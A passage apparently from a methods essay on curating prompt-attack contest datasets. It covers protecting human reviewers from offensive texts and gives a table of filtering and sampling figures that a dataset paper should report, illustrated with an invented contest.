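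People who saw softened comments rated the hate as less severe, so a project that used their ratings would understate how offensive its data was. Reviewers also need the original wording to judge whether an insult helped an attack or merely expressed frustration. Softened text might be good enough for an initial sorting of attacks by strategy, provided reviewers can easily open the original.

Park and colleagues cite better results for images, where blurring or greyscaling improved moderators' mood without making them less accurate. During breaks between tasks, positive videos helped in one earlier study, but cute and relaxing pictures made no difference in another.

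Reading less may be the most dependable way to protect reviewers. In the invented contest, reviewers can read a random sample of 500 flagged texts, avoid the other 85%, and still get a good estimate of what the flagged texts contain. Organisers can also divide the reading among several people, let them skip subjects they find especially upsetting, and pay for counselling. They should give any skipped texts to someone else, because leaving them out would create another selection effect.

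### What a dataset paper should report

Most of the necessary figures cost little to collect while a project is running and may be impossible to reconstruct later. Toyer and colleagues left many of them out of their paper on Tensor Trust. A paper on a new dataset should include at least these:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The classifier's exact version, the scoring dates, the categories and the threshold | To repeat the scoring, or to judge whether an update affected it |
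| Whether the classifier scored the attack, the answer or the full prompt | To tell offensive attacks from polite ones that produced offensive answers |
| Flags in each category, and how many texts the project blocked, deleted or edited | To see how much is missing and at which stage it went |
| How many flagged and unflagged texts people read, how they chose them, and how many broke the rules | To estimate precision and recall |
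| Each strategy's frequency and success rate before and after removal | To see which strategies the filter affected most |
| How many strategies reviewers saw only once | To estimate how many of the unread attacks use unfamiliar strategies |
| How many accounts the organisers banned, when, and what happened to their earlier attacks | To judge how much the bans could have cost |
| The rules that participants saw, with the dates of any changes | To judge what people may have avoided writing |
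| Where the removed text is and who can apply to see it | To check the other figures |

In the invented contest, the organisers deleted 3,360 of 100,000 attacks after reading a random 500 of them. Profane attacks made up about 4% of the submissions but only 1.7% of the published data.
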